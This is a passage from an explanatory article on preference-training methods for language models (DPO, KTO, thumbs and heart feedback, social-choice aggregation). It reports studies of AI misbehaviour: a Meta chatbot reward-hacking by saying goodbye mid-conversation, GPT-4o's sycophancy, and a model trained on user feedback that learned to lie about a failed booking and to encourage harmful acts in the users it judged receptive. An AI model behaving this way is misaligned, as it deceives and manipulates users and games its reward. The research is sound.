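| Rejected only, DPO-style penalty | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| Human chosen and rejected, DPO | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| Rejected plus own responses, DPO | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
| Rejected plus own responses, new loss | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |
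| As above, without moral instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |

The new method reduced harmfulness the most, including against DPO on the full dataset, which reached −3.16 with about 23 times as many human labels. Ordinary DPO also improved a lot when the model's own responses replaced the human-chosen ones, which supports the complaint about the chosen responses. But helpfulness fell, and the reward model that measured harmfulness was trained on the same dataset.

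When Alpaca wrote its own responses for training, the prompts included instructions to behave morally. Without those instructions, as the last row shows, the method barely reduced harmfulness and did worse than using no extra responses. The only human-labelled responses were the rejected ones, but the model also had good examples to move towards, which it had produced under instruction. It was partly learning to behave without the instructions as it already did with them. The rejections mattered too, because imitating the instructed responses alone lowered harmfulness only to −1.44. The experiment shows that a developer can do without humans picking the best responses, but it doesn't show that rejections alone are enough.

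### When the probability moves to the wrong response

Pairing a rejected response with a chosen one doesn't guarantee that the chosen one becomes more likely, since DPO often makes both less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) and show that the lost probability can go to responses that mean the opposite of the chosen one.

They trained small and medium-sized models on a single prompt that asked the model to say, in one token, whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained.

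This happens because of how models represent words. Each token has a vector, a list of numbers, and its logit measures how well that vector lines up with the model's internal state. Suppose the vectors have only one number, running from negative to affirmative, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its internal state in the direction of the difference, −1 − (−2) = 1, which is towards "Yes". Each logit changes by the token's own number times this direction, so "Yes" goes up by 1, "No" goes down by 1 and "Never" goes down by 2. This widens the gap between "No" and "Never" as intended, but it also makes "Yes" more likely. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but the same thing happens when the chosen and rejected tokens share most of their meaning, because subtracting one vector from the other cancels the part they share.

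The same failure can occur with whole responses. Razin and colleagues used preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often. Its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful responses. Worst flags could easily create the same kind of pair, in which the rejected response is also a refusal. If a model already refuses most dangerous requests, a batch will often contain only refusals, and the judge must still flag one as the worst.

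*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a related problem called the squeezing effect, which happens when training lowers the probability of something the model was already unlikely to write. The next table shows the same kind of update as in the apple problem, but for a token with a probability of only 5%.

| Token | Before | After penalising the last token |
|---|---|---|
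| Favourite | 80% | 90.7% |
| Second choice | 10% | 5.6% |
| Third choice | 5% | 2.7% |
| Rejected | 5% | 1.0% |

The rejected token lost 4 percentage points, but the favourite gained nearly 11. The rest came from the other two tokens, which nobody had rejected. For a small update, a token gains only if its probability is greater than this threshold:

(sum of all the squared probabilities) − (probability of the rejected token)

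Here the threshold is 0.655 − 0.05 = 0.605, and only the favourite exceeds it. In the apple problem the threshold was 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10, so every alternative gained. Squeezing is worst when the model has a strong favourite and the rejected response is rare, as when a mostly safe model is trained to reject a response from the lower tail.

If tokens had separate logits, the upward push on a chosen token would cancel these side effects. In real responses, the chosen and rejected texts soon diverge, so the upward and downward pushes follow different words and no longer cancel. Ren and Sutherland tracked how probabilities changed during DPO in models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets. The chosen responses, the rejected responses and rephrased versions of both all became less likely, while the log-probability of the tokens the model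 already favoured rose from −113 to −63. Ren and Sutherland suggest this is why models sometimes repeat phrases after long preference training.

The mathematics experiments mostly avoid squeezing because they penalise the model only for responses it has just written, which are usually fairly likely under the model. A fixed dataset of rejected responses from other models doesn't prevent squeezing in this way, because it can include responses the model would be unlikely to write.

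### Preventing the side effects

Razin and colleagues remove the pairs most likely to cause displacement. They add up the model's internal vectors over all the tokens of each response, then calculate:

score = (chosen sum · rejected sum) − (chosen sum · chosen sum)

The dot denotes the dot product of two vectors. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. With the one-number vectors above, "No" against "Never" scores 2 − 1 = 1, and "No" against "Yes" scores −1 − 1 = −2. Filtering out high-scoring pairs prevented the drop in refusals, and did so better than adding a term to the training loss that teaches the model to imitate the chosen responses.

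This advice is in tension with Huang and Goyal's finding that pairs with fewer irrelevant differences train a better model. Huang and Goyal counted word edits. Razin and colleagues compared internal vectors and found that word-level measures did not identify the harmful pairs. Even so, a developer who selects very similar pairs to improve helpfulness should check that the model still refuses unsafe requests.

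To reduce squeezing, Ren and Sutherland train the model to imitate both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. The rejected responses are then no longer improbable, so pushing them down does less damage elsewhere. They compared this model with one that had imitated only the chosen responses. With ChatGPT as the judge, it won 47% of comparisons before DPO and 69% after both models had four rounds of DPO. With Claude 3 as the judge, the figures were 47% and 60%. The method is reasonable when the rejected responses are merely mediocre, but when they are dangerous, it teaches the model to write them and relies on DPO to undo that.

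Later work tries to control the push. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes squeezing in vision-language models to an oversized push on rejected responses that the model already distinguishes easily. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren's thesis, extends the analysis to GRPO and calculates a per-token score that can identify harmful updates before they happen. Tang and colleagues temporarily give extra weight to the likely tokens in wrong responses and the unlikely tokens in right ones. Squeezing is mildest when the penalised token is likely. Their method raised the average score on five reasoning benchmarks by 3.3 to 4.6 points over DAPO, depending on the model.

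### Are prohibitions easier to learn than preferences?

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) argues that, at a deeper level, rejections work because what makes a response wrong is simpler than what makes one better. Which response is better depends on who is asking, what they know and how accuracy, tone and detail trade off, so no finite set of comparisons can capture it. A model trained on comparisons instead learns surface features that tend to go with approval, such as agreeing with the user. In Cheng's view, errors are discrete, independent of one another, verifiable and stable across contexts, so people could in principle list them all. Each prohibition removes some responses and restores none, so after enough prohibitions, almost anything that remains is acceptable.

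Cheng presents no experiments and relies on results like those above and others such as KTO, but these results fit his explanation poorly. In the mathematics experiments, one program labelled each answer right or wrong. "Right" is as discrete and verifiable as "wrong", so the advantage of penalties must come from how training uses the labels. In Duan and colleagues' experiment, rejections worked well only alongside good examples. Cheng's contrast is really between absolute rules and relative comparisons. Flagging the worst response is also a relative comparison, so it depends on the same trade-offs as picking the best.

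The premise that people can list all harms is true only of broad categories, which have vague boundaries. "Do not give dangerous advice" is one rule, but applying it to a new response means deciding how much risk is acceptable. Developers could write more precise rules, but these would never cover everything. If they wrote a rule against mixing bleach with ammonia, they would also need one for every other hazardous mixture, and that list has no obvious end.

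Whether a response is harmful also depends on context. A dose of medicine that is right for an adult may be dangerous for a child, and a description of how a scam works may help a victim or a scammer. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about what counts as a negative example and that strict training may suppress responses that are appropriate in context. Prohibitions can also conflict. If a user describes an emergency and has nobody else to ask, a model can't follow both a rule against giving medical instructions and a rule against leaving someone in danger.

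Cheng's convergence claim is correct as a statement about sets, since removing responses from a list of permitted ones can't make it longer. But the list may still contain harmful responses that nobody thought to prohibit, and a model that refuses every request breaks none of his example rules. Training also moves probability between responses instead of deleting them from a list, and Razin and colleagues' model became more likely to comply with unsafe requests while it was being trained to prefer some refusals over others.

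He also predicts from this argument that more capable models will write shorter, denser responses, because they have learned more about what to leave out. This prediction is about capability rather than training on penalties, but the available evidence on penalties doesn't support it. Tang and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both found that learning from negative responses made a model's responses longer, while learning from positive responses made them shorter.

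Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive feedback, and proposes prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency. This narrower proposal is sensible where a violation is easy to recognise, such as fabricating a citation or disclosing someone's private address. It is less useful in the medicine dose example, where the judge has to know who is asking before deciding what to prohibit.

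## What do thumbs up and thumbs down teach?

A thumbs up or thumbs down rates one response, so a developer can train on it without other responses to compare. The simplest method is to fit a classifier, a model that predicts the chance of a thumbs up from the prompt and the response. If s is the predicted chance, the loss is −log s for a thumbs up and −log(1 − s) for a thumbs down. With enough labels, s approaches the share of judges who approve of that kind of response, and the developer can use it as the reward in reinforcement learning.

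The reward can also be the log-odds, log[s/(1 − s)], instead of s, and the choice matters for very bad responses. Under the threshold model with the bar at 0, judges approve of A in the carpet example 88% of the time, B 73%, C 50% and D 2%. If D's utility were −8 instead of −4, s would fall by less than two percentage points, while the log-odds would fall from −4 to −8. A reward equal to s therefore barely separates bad advice from lethal advice. The log-odds separate them better but are hard to estimate when almost every label is a thumbs down.

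### How KTO works

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) trains the language model on thumbs labels directly, without a classifier, much as DPO trains it on pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gambles. In this theory, people see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point, and a typical person weighs a loss about 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. KTO keeps the reference point and allows separate weights for good and bad labels. For each labelled response:

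r = log[p(response) / q(response)]

z = KL divergence of the model in training from the reference model

loss for a thumbs up = λ_up · [1 − σ(β(r − z))]

loss for a thumbs down = λ_down · [1 − σ(β(z − r))]

As in DPO, p is the probability under the model being trained and q is the probability under the reference model. The total loss is the average over all labels. At the start of training, r and z are both zero, so with weights of 1 the loss on every label is 0.5.

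The reference point z measures how far the model has moved overall. The loss on an approved response falls below 0.5 only when the response's log probability has risen by more than z. Suppose β is 0.1 and an update doubles A's probability, which makes r 0.69. If the model has otherwise hardly changed, the loss on a thumbs up for A falls to 0.483. If the model has moved by 0.69 nats overall, r − z is zero and the loss is still 0.5.

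Calculating z properly would require generating new responses at every step. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a small group with the response to a different prompt, average log(p/q) over these pairs, and use zero if the average is negative. They treat z as a constant in each update, so it affects the size of the update but doesn't directly pull the model back towards the original model. Leaving z out lowered accuracy by 4.0 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and by 3.6 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

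KTO's updates are largest when r equals z and shrink as r moves away from z in either direction. As with Tang and Feng's Mallows-RMJ loss, this limits the damage from wrong labels, but it also weakens corrections that the model needs. If training has already made a harmful response much more likely, a thumbs down on it has almost no effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO can fail to learn from difficult examples, and suggest using a smaller β and more passes through the data.

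### Seeking praise or avoiding complaint

The two weights determine how much approval a response needs before KTO makes it more likely. Suppose a share s of the labels on a response are thumbs up, and write m for β(r − z). The average loss on that response is a constant plus:

σ(m) · [λ_down·(1 − s) − λ_up·s]

If the bracket is negative, raising m reduces the loss, so training makes the response more likely. This happens when:

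s > λ_down / (λ_up + λ_down)

If thumbs up and thumbs down count equally, a response needs more than 50% approval. If thumbs down count four times as much, it needs more than 80%, and if thumbs up count four times as much, it needs more than 20%. The next table shows roughly where KTO would end up on the carpet batch if the reference model wrote each of the four responses a quarter of the time and judges labelled them equally often.

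| Weights | Approval needed | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 62% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Thumbs down count four times as much | 80% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Thumbs up count four times as much | 20% | 45% | 35% | 20% | 0% |

Weighting thumbs down heavily teaches the model to avoid complaints, so it keeps only the response that few people dislike. Weighting thumbs up heavily makes it keep a response that half the judges dislike. Reweighting has much less effect on a classifier, because it multiplies the odds of a thumbs up by the same factor for every response, which leaves the gaps in log-odds between responses unchanged.

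The weights also have to suit the mix of labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that λ_up times the number of thumbs up is between 1 and 1.5 times λ_down times the number of thumbs down. By the formula above, a ratio of 1 sets the required approval at the average approval in the data, and a higher ratio sets it slightly lower. If there are ten thumbs down for every thumbs up, average approval is 9%, and the recommended range puts the required approval between 6% and 9%. Equal weights would keep the required approval at 50%, so training would make almost every response less likely.

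Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether KTO depends on data that came from preference pairs. They discarded 90% of the good examples used to train Llama-7B and raised λ_up, the weight on good examples, to 13.33 to correct the imbalance. The model still did better than one trained with DPO on the full data. With equal numbers of good and bad examples, changing the weights mostly reduced accuracy. On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy fell from 52.6% with equal weights to 30.5% when λ_up was half of λ_down, the weight on bad examples, and to 45.3% when it was double. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving more weight to thumbs down for tasks such as preventing toxicity, but their benchmarks cover reasoning, coding and knowledge, so they can't show whether that works.

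### KTO compared with pairwise methods

Most comparisons of KTO and DPO start with preference pairs and split them for KTO, treating the chosen response as a thumbs up and the rejected one as a thumbs down. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test, a model trained with KTO solved 53.5% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 40.0% for DPO. KTO still reached 50.0% with only one response from each pair, so its advantage over DPO didn't depend on having both.

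Part of the explanation may be that people contradict one another. Suppose 60% of judges prefer one response and 40% prefer another. DPO's optimum can favour the minority's choice if the reference model was much more likely to write it (more than about 58 times as likely when β is 0.1). KTO with equal weights pushes towards the majority's choice. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore recommend KTO for labels that are noisy, contradictory or naturally yes-or-no, and expect DPO to do better on clean, consistent pairs.

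Newer results vary by task. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on safety judgments about cybercrime and tested them on prompts about violence. When they trained OLMo-3-7B without an imitation stage first, a moderation tool passed 76.5% of its responses after KTO and 58.1% after DPO. But KTO generalised poorly in summarisation. When a Llama model was trained with KTO on Reddit posts, its win rate was 38 points lower on news articles. With DPO, the win rate dropped 32 points in a similar test.

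*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) used programs that passed or failed tests as its good and bad examples. KTO and DPO scored within 1.2 points of each other on all seven measures. For agents that search the web, *Bathys* (2026) found KTO stronger and more stable, but notes that the two methods used the data in different forms, so the loss function may not be the only cause of the difference. These results suggest that KTO is at least competitive with DPO, and that a developer who has only yes-or-no labels can use it without losing much performance. The studies hardly test what a model would learn from people's thumbs up and thumbs down, because the labels came from pairs, test results or stronger models.

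### Training on hearts at Meta

A thumbs up or thumbs down records whether the user was satisfied. A trained judge who also gives a yes or no applies a written standard instead, so the judge may approve a correct refusal that annoys the user.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe an experiment on Meta's AI chatbot that used the heart emoji that users can attach to a response. They preferred hearts to thumbs up because hearts correlated more strongly with people continuing to use the chatbot. If the share of responses with a heart on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up.

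Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers built a dataset of a million examples, 10% of them with hearts, and trained a classifier based on Llama 3 8B to predict which responses would get hearts. On new data, the classifier had an 85% chance of scoring a random response with a heart above a random one without. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests.

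They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with three rewards, one for hearts and two from reward models trained on expert judgments of helpfulness and safety. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight on hearts. Each version received at least a million prompts from real users.

| Measure | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
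| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase means about 1,280 per million messages instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller increase runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Responses became more cheerful but not longer.

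The farewells are an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the developers wanted. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The classifier learned this association, and the model with the highest heart weight began saying goodbye in the middle of conversations, sometimes in every turn. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

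The classifier was also poor at telling true statements from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. Filtering its training data for safety barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward. They considered 0.1 the better weight and suggested that future training reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high.

### Can a classifier rank responses to the same prompt?

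A thumbs up or down may reflect the topic, the user's mood or an earlier part of the conversation as well as the response. Comparing pairs of responses avoids much of this problem, because both responses follow the same conversation. Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a classifier loses without pairs, using Anthropic's public dataset of human judgments about helpfulness.

Researchers randomly kept one response from each pair, labelled it 1 if people had preferred it and 0 if they hadn't, and trained a classifier on these single responses. They also trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on the complete pairs. On new pairs, the classifier was about 3% less accurate than the reward model at identifying the preferred response. The difference narrowed with more data and was marginal beyond 100,000 examples.

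The result is encouraging for developers who have only single labels, but the test was easier than real thumbs data. The researchers chose at random which response to keep, so every prompt was equally likely to come with a label of 1 or 0, and the classifier couldn't lower its loss by learning which conversations people enjoy. A classifier trained on Meta's live data could lower its loss this way, and the farewells suggest that it did.

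### Who leaves a thumb?

Most users leave no feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of a chat tool for software developers gave a thumbs up or down on about 0.6% of turns, in 2% of conversations. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) observes that satisfied and dissatisfied users click feedback buttons more often than neutral users.

Suppose 10,000 people see each of two responses. The first leaves everyone mildly content, and 0.1% of them give it a thumbs up. The second delights 20% of people, of whom 2% give it a thumbs up, and annoys 10%, of whom 1% give it a thumbs down. The other 70% are mildly content, and 0.1% of them give it a thumbs up. The first response gets 10 thumbs up, while the second gets 47 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down.

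| How training counts the labels | Response that leaves everyone content | Response that delights some and annoys others |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up only, with silence as a negative | 10 | 47 |
| KTO, equal weights | 10 | 37 |
| KTO, thumbs down count four times as much | 10 | 7 |
| Classifier, share of thumbs up among labels | 100% | 82% |

The KTO figures, which determine the size of the first updates, are the weighted thumbs up minus the weighted thumbs down. Meta's classifier used the first method with hearts instead of thumbs, so a merely satisfactory response and an infuriating one both counted as zero. This setup rewards a model for earning praise but doesn't directly penalize it for drawing complaints.

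Some dissatisfied users may never find the buttons. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined 32 AI products that ask users for feedback. Common problems included unclear wording and hard-to-find feedback tools. A low rate of thumbs down is therefore weak evidence that users are satisfied.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

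In a longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down to its existing rewards. OpenAI believed that the update's combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses, so the new reward probably made the problem worse.

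OpenAI didn't measure how much of the change in the model's behavior came from thumbs. The update also included changes to memory and newer data, and each part had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so the episode is weaker evidence about thumbs than Meta's experiment, which varied only the weight on hearts.

OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users appeared to like the update, but that trial relied on thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had become better at winning approval would probably pass. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and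 later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the measurements look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and invite volunteers to try some models early. It said it would change how it uses feedback in training to put much more weight on long-term satisfaction.

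### Learning which users to mislead

Before this episode, researchers had warned about training on users' approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to the users, and the researchers then used KTO to train it on the conversations with especially good and bad ratings.

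Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users sought support for drug use or violence and rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them. In another test, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from details about them and encouraged harmful behaviour mainly with them, while treating the others appropriately. The other users' feedback did not prevent this, because they rated only responses written for people like themselves. A paid judge is harder to target, since the model usually has no information about who will rate its response.

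Safety measures had mixed results. Adding safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking test, however, this stopped the lies about successful bookings but left the model trying to steer users away from booking. The simulated users were designed to reward harmful responses, so the experiments show what such feedback can teach but not how common such feedback is.

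Ratings from real users give some support to the concern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 user-rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations in which Claude might give users false beliefs, make value judgments for them or take over their personal decisions. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

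Ratings also depended on whether users noticed the harm. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, and many of these users expressed regret. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different response, so the data don't prove that they preferred the risky one. But the data suggest that ratings can't reflect a harm the user hasn't recognised. In the carpet example, someone who thanks the model for D before mixing the chemicals would give a thumbs up to the most dangerous response in the batch.

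Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit the same risky behaviour and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 responses to each. Choosing the responses with the highest rewards neither substantially raised nor lowered the share that were risky, whereas users had appeared to prefer risky responses.

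## What happens when the people giving feedback disagree?

The logit and Bradley-Terry models describe one judge who may choose inconsistently but always has the same standard. Real datasets combine labels from many people, who often want different things. Each label then works like a vote, and the feedback format determines the voting rule.

### Formats as voting rules

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should use this theory to choose how they collect and combine feedback. Each common feedback format corresponds to a standard voting rule.

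| Format | Voting rule | Winning response |
|---|---|---|
| Best pick | Plurality | The one that judges most often put first |
| Worst flag | Veto (anti-plurality) | The one that judges least often put last |
| Thumbs label | Approval | The one with the most approvals |
| Comparisons of all pairs | Borda count | The one that wins the most comparisons |

These rules can produce different results from the same votes. Suppose a user wants a joke for a wedding speech, and ten judges rank four responses from best to worst. A is risqué, B is warm, C is a pun and D is a cliché. Four judges rank them A, B, C, D, three rank them B, C, D, A, and three rank them C, B, D, A. The Borda count gives a response one point each time a judge ranks it above another response.

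| Response | Best picks | Worst flags | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 23 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 19 |
| D | 0 | 4 | 6 |

Six of the ten judges think A is the worst joke, but it still gets the most best picks because those six split theirs between B and C. B wins the Borda count, and B and C tie on worst flags.

A reward model reproduces these differences. If the developer pairs each response picked as best with the three others, a response's score is the logarithm of the number of times it was picked, so A ranks first, 0.29 ahead of B and C. If the developer instead pairs each response flagged as worst with the three others, a response's score is minus the logarithm of the number of times it was flagged, and A ranks last, 0.41 behind D.

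When judges give approvals, the winner depends on how good each judge thinks a joke must be to deserve a thumbs-up. If every judge approves only their favourite, A wins, as it does when judges pick the best. If everyone approves their top two, B wins with ten approvals, against six for C and four for A. If A's supporters approve only A, B's supporters approve B and C, and C's supporters approve only C, then C wins with six approvals, against four for A and three for B. The judges' rankings are the same in all three cases, so a developer who sees only the approvals can't tell whether judges rank the jokes differently or just have different standards for approving them.

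Judges rarely all see the same batch. A response that a judge places at quantile F wins a batch of k with probability F^(k−1), so its win rate is the average of F^(k−1) over all judges. For example, 40% of judges might place a divisive response at quantile 0.95 and 60% at 0.05, while everyone places a moderate response at 0.6.

| Outcome | Divisive response | Moderate response |
|---|---|---|
| Wins a pair | 41% | 60% |
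| Best of four | 34% | 22% |
| Worst of four | 51% | 6% |

The moderate response does better than the divisive one when judges compare pairs, but worse when they pick the best of four. This is because the divisive response's enthusiasts pick it 86% of the time, while each judge picks the moderate response only 22% of the time. Larger batches therefore give enthusiasts more influence when judges pick the best response, and objectors more influence when judges flag the worst.

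### Why pairwise training gives a Borda count

The Borda count matters most in practice because developers mostly collect comparisons between two responses. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by Borda count when the labels depend on hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects a label but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the judge was or which instructions they followed. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each response any score.

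The reason is simple. At the lowest loss, the scores r of the reward model satisfy this equation for every response x:

Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ P(x over y)

Both sums run over the other responses. The left side is the number of comparisons the model predicts x will win, and the right side is the number x wins on average, which is its Borda count. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted total, so it also has a higher Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929. They add that the same order determines which responses gain most, relative to the reference model, when a developer trains a language model on these scores.

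For the ten judges, the equation gives scores of about 1.32 for B, 0.82 for C, 0 for A and −0.76 for D. The model therefore predicts that 68% of judges prefer A to D, but only 40% do. A scores higher because it won 40% of its comparisons with B and C, while D won none. A single score per response can't show that more judges rank A first than D, and that more also rank it last.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. As Halpern and colleagues explain, this changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. B still comes first, but A drops to last because it wins none.

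The Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable, which is a reasonable way to settle many disagreements but can favour bland responses. Near-copies can also change the winner. If the batch included two slightly worse versions of C, C would beat B by 39 points to 37, because each copy is one more response for C to beat. The number of near-copies a model happens to produce can therefore affect what it learns. Judges can gain by misreporting their rankings, too. If C's three supporters ranked B last instead of second, B would fall to 17 points and C would win with 19.

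Actual reward models also have to score many responses with shared parameters, and this can break even the most basic guarantee, that if every judge prefers one response to another, it will score higher. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem from *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) which shows that this can happen with a linear reward model.

### What pairwise labels leave out

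Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking of responses matches their ranking by average utility if disagreement is random noise with the same distribution for every response. The two rankings can differ when some people care much more than others. In their example, most users of a college admissions chatbot come from well-off families and slightly prefer responses that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The few who need the grant benefit greatly from hearing about it, but the chatbot learns to mention it less.

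The order can be wrong even when the majority favours the response with the highest average utility. Suppose 60% of judges value X at 10 and the rest at 0, 90% value Y at 3 and the rest at 1, and everyone values Z at 2. X has the highest average, 6 compared with 2.8 for Y, and 60% prefer it to each of the others. Y still wins the Borda count, because 90% prefer Y to Z.

No other way of fitting the same labels can solve this in general, because the labels record which response each judge prefers but not by how much. If half of the judges gain 3 from a response and half lose 1, the average is +1. If half gain 1 and half lose 3, the average is −1. In both cases, the judges split evenly when they compare the response with one worth 0, so the labels are identical.

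Pairwise labels also can't always distinguish a compromise from a divisive response. If one judge ranks three responses X, Y, Z from best to worst and another ranks them Z, Y, X, every pair is tied and Y is nobody's worst. If the rankings are Y, X, Z and Z, X, Y, every pair is still tied, but Y is one judge's favourite and the other's worst. Asking each judge to pick the best of the three would distinguish the cases, because someone would pick Y only in the second. Halpern and colleagues report a more general result by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, who found that under certain assumptions, best picks from three responses reveal essentially the whole distribution of judges' utilities. Two comparisons from each judge can also be enough under suitable assumptions, if the developer records that they came from the same person.

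### Learning a distribution of utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model estimates a range of utilities for each response instead of one score. In one version, the range is a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. The loss for a pair in which a judge preferred x to y is:

loss = −log Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(s(x)² + s(y)²) )

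Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. If a single score can't capture people's preferences about a response, the model can widen its curve for that response. The other version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced utility levels.

A developer can then score each response by a low quantile of its range instead of the mean. If a refusal has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its 1st percentile is about −1.2. A harmful response that some judges find very helpful might have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, which puts its 1st percentile at −2.5. The refusal therefore gets the higher score, even though its mean is lower.

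They tested this on Anthropic's public dataset, in which people judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The two parts had such different prompts that a reward model could predict which standard applied. To hide the standard, they had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the other standard. They then trained reward models from Llama-2-7B and measured how often each scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, and how often it matched people's judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

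| Reward model | Labels | Prefers harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal curve, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal curve, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

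Both versions did worse than the standard model when the researchers used the mean, so learning a range did not help by itself. Using the low quantile reduced the preference for harmful responses, but accuracy was about two points lower than the standard model's. The method also detected the mixture of standards. With the normal curve, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined.

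The researchers did not train a language model with these scores, and their data split about evenly between two standards, which makes disagreement easy to detect. The method also can't recover information that the labels lack. The two groups above, with averages of +1 and −1, would produce the same estimated range, so its width depends partly on the assumed shape of the curve. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) identifies a related problem, which is that anonymous two-way labels can't distinguish people who firmly disagree from people who had no real preference but had to choose.

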